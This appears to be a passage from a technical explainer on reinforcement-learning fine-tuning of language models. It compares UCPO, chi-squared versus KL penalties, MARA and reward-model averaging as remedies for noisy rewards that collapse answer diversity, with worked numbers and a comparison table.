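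When a program can check the answers, the threshold is less of a problem. Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which adds a penalty to GRPO for spreading probability unevenly among correct answers. The penalty shifts part of the learning signal from common correct answers to rarer ones without changing the total.

They argue for equal probabilities on grounds of robustness, since some correct answers may later stop working unpredictably. With six answers, an even policy keeps five sixths of its probability if it loses any one of them, whereas a policy that gives one answer 99% of the time could be left with 1%. They prove that the even policy has the best worst case. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 and a very small entropy bonus also leads to equal probabilities in the limit. Neither argument implies that all correct solutions are equally useful to a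 reader, yet the even policy gives a clumsy proof the same probability as an elegant one.

Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by as much as 10 percentage points. The variety of equations among correct solutions rose by up to 45%. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive with other methods, and UCPO added negligible training time.

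UCPO acts directly on sampling noise, because its correction depends on how often the current policy gives each answer. MARA's bonus depends only on the reference model, so it doesn't grow when an answer becomes rare during training. But UCPO can only promote correct answers that appear in the sample, so it would work best before a solution has become very rare. The UCPO experiments used no KL penalty and no learned reward model, so its value for essays or stories is untested.

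### A gentler penalty

Replacing the KL penalty with a different one changes how an answer's probability depends on its score. Huang and colleagues (2024) make the case for a chi-squared penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In its pure form, this penalty is

½ · Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y),

multiplied by β. The factor of one half makes it agree with the KL penalty for small changes. Setting the derivative for each answer to a common constant gives the best policy:

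π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability relative to the reference model now rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. Answers that score below c get no probability at all.

With only two answers, this is no gentler than the KL penalty. If two equally common answers differ in reward by 0.1, the higher-scoring one gets 75% of the probability at β = 0.1, compared with 73% under the KL penalty. At β = 0.05 it gets 100%, compared with 88%.

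The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty appears when there are many answers. With a thousand equally good answers and noise of σ = 0.5, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.25 leaves about 440 effective answers, compared with 135 under the KL penalty. With the chi-squared penalty, roughly 48 answers still have some probability at β = 0.01, and about six do at β = 0.001. Under the KL penalty, the policy would have collapsed onto one or a few answers well before β got that small.

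At β = 0.25, the chi-squared policy also raises the average score less, by 0.57 compared with 1.0 under the KL penalty, and any real improvement shrinks in the same proportion. Raising β to about 0.43 under the KL penalty would give the same gain and leave more answers, about 520. When the reference model gives all answers equally often, no penalty can do better on this measure, because the KL target has the highest entropy of all policies with the same average score. The benefit of the chi-squared penalty is therefore that a few extreme scores take over less quickly when β is too small.

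### Which remedy for which noise

The right remedy depends on the source of the spurious reward gap. A remedy that treats all gaps alike weakens a shared bias only as much as it weakens people's real preferences. To remove the bias and keep those preferences, developers need outside information about which features should not matter.

| Remedy | Random errors in the reward model | Bias shared by reward models | Sampling noise | Small real differences |
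|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise β or shrink scores | Weakened | Weakened | Little effect once an answer is rare | Weakened equally |
| Reward clustering | Removed within the margin | Removed within the margin | Creates exact ties that remain exposed | Lost within the margin |
| Average reward models | Reduced | Remains | No effect | Kept |
| Train on ties | Little effect | Reduced for the features varied | No effect | Kept if the ties are accurate |
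| Bound with a sigmoid | Weakened, most near the limits | Weakened, most near the limits | No effect | Weakened, most near the limits |
| MARA | Removed above the threshold | Removed above the threshold | Many runs kept both answers in a simple test | Lost above the threshold |
| UCPO | Untested with a reward model | Untested with a reward model | Counteracted while answers still appear | Ignored among correct answers |
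| Chi-squared penalty | Weakened in large pools | Weakened in large pools | No direct effect | Weakened in large pools |

Some of these remedies should work better together, such as averaging reward models and then applying a threshold to the average score. If answers come in two grades of quality and the noise in each score has a standard deviation half the distance between the grades, a threshold halfway between them separates a good answer from a bad one only 71% of the time. It gives two answers of the same grade the same reward 73% of the time. Averaging four reward models with independent errors before applying the threshold would halve the noise and raise both figures to about 95%. If the errors were as correlated as Afrin and Shihab's panel of four suggests, averaging would reduce the noise by less than a fifth.
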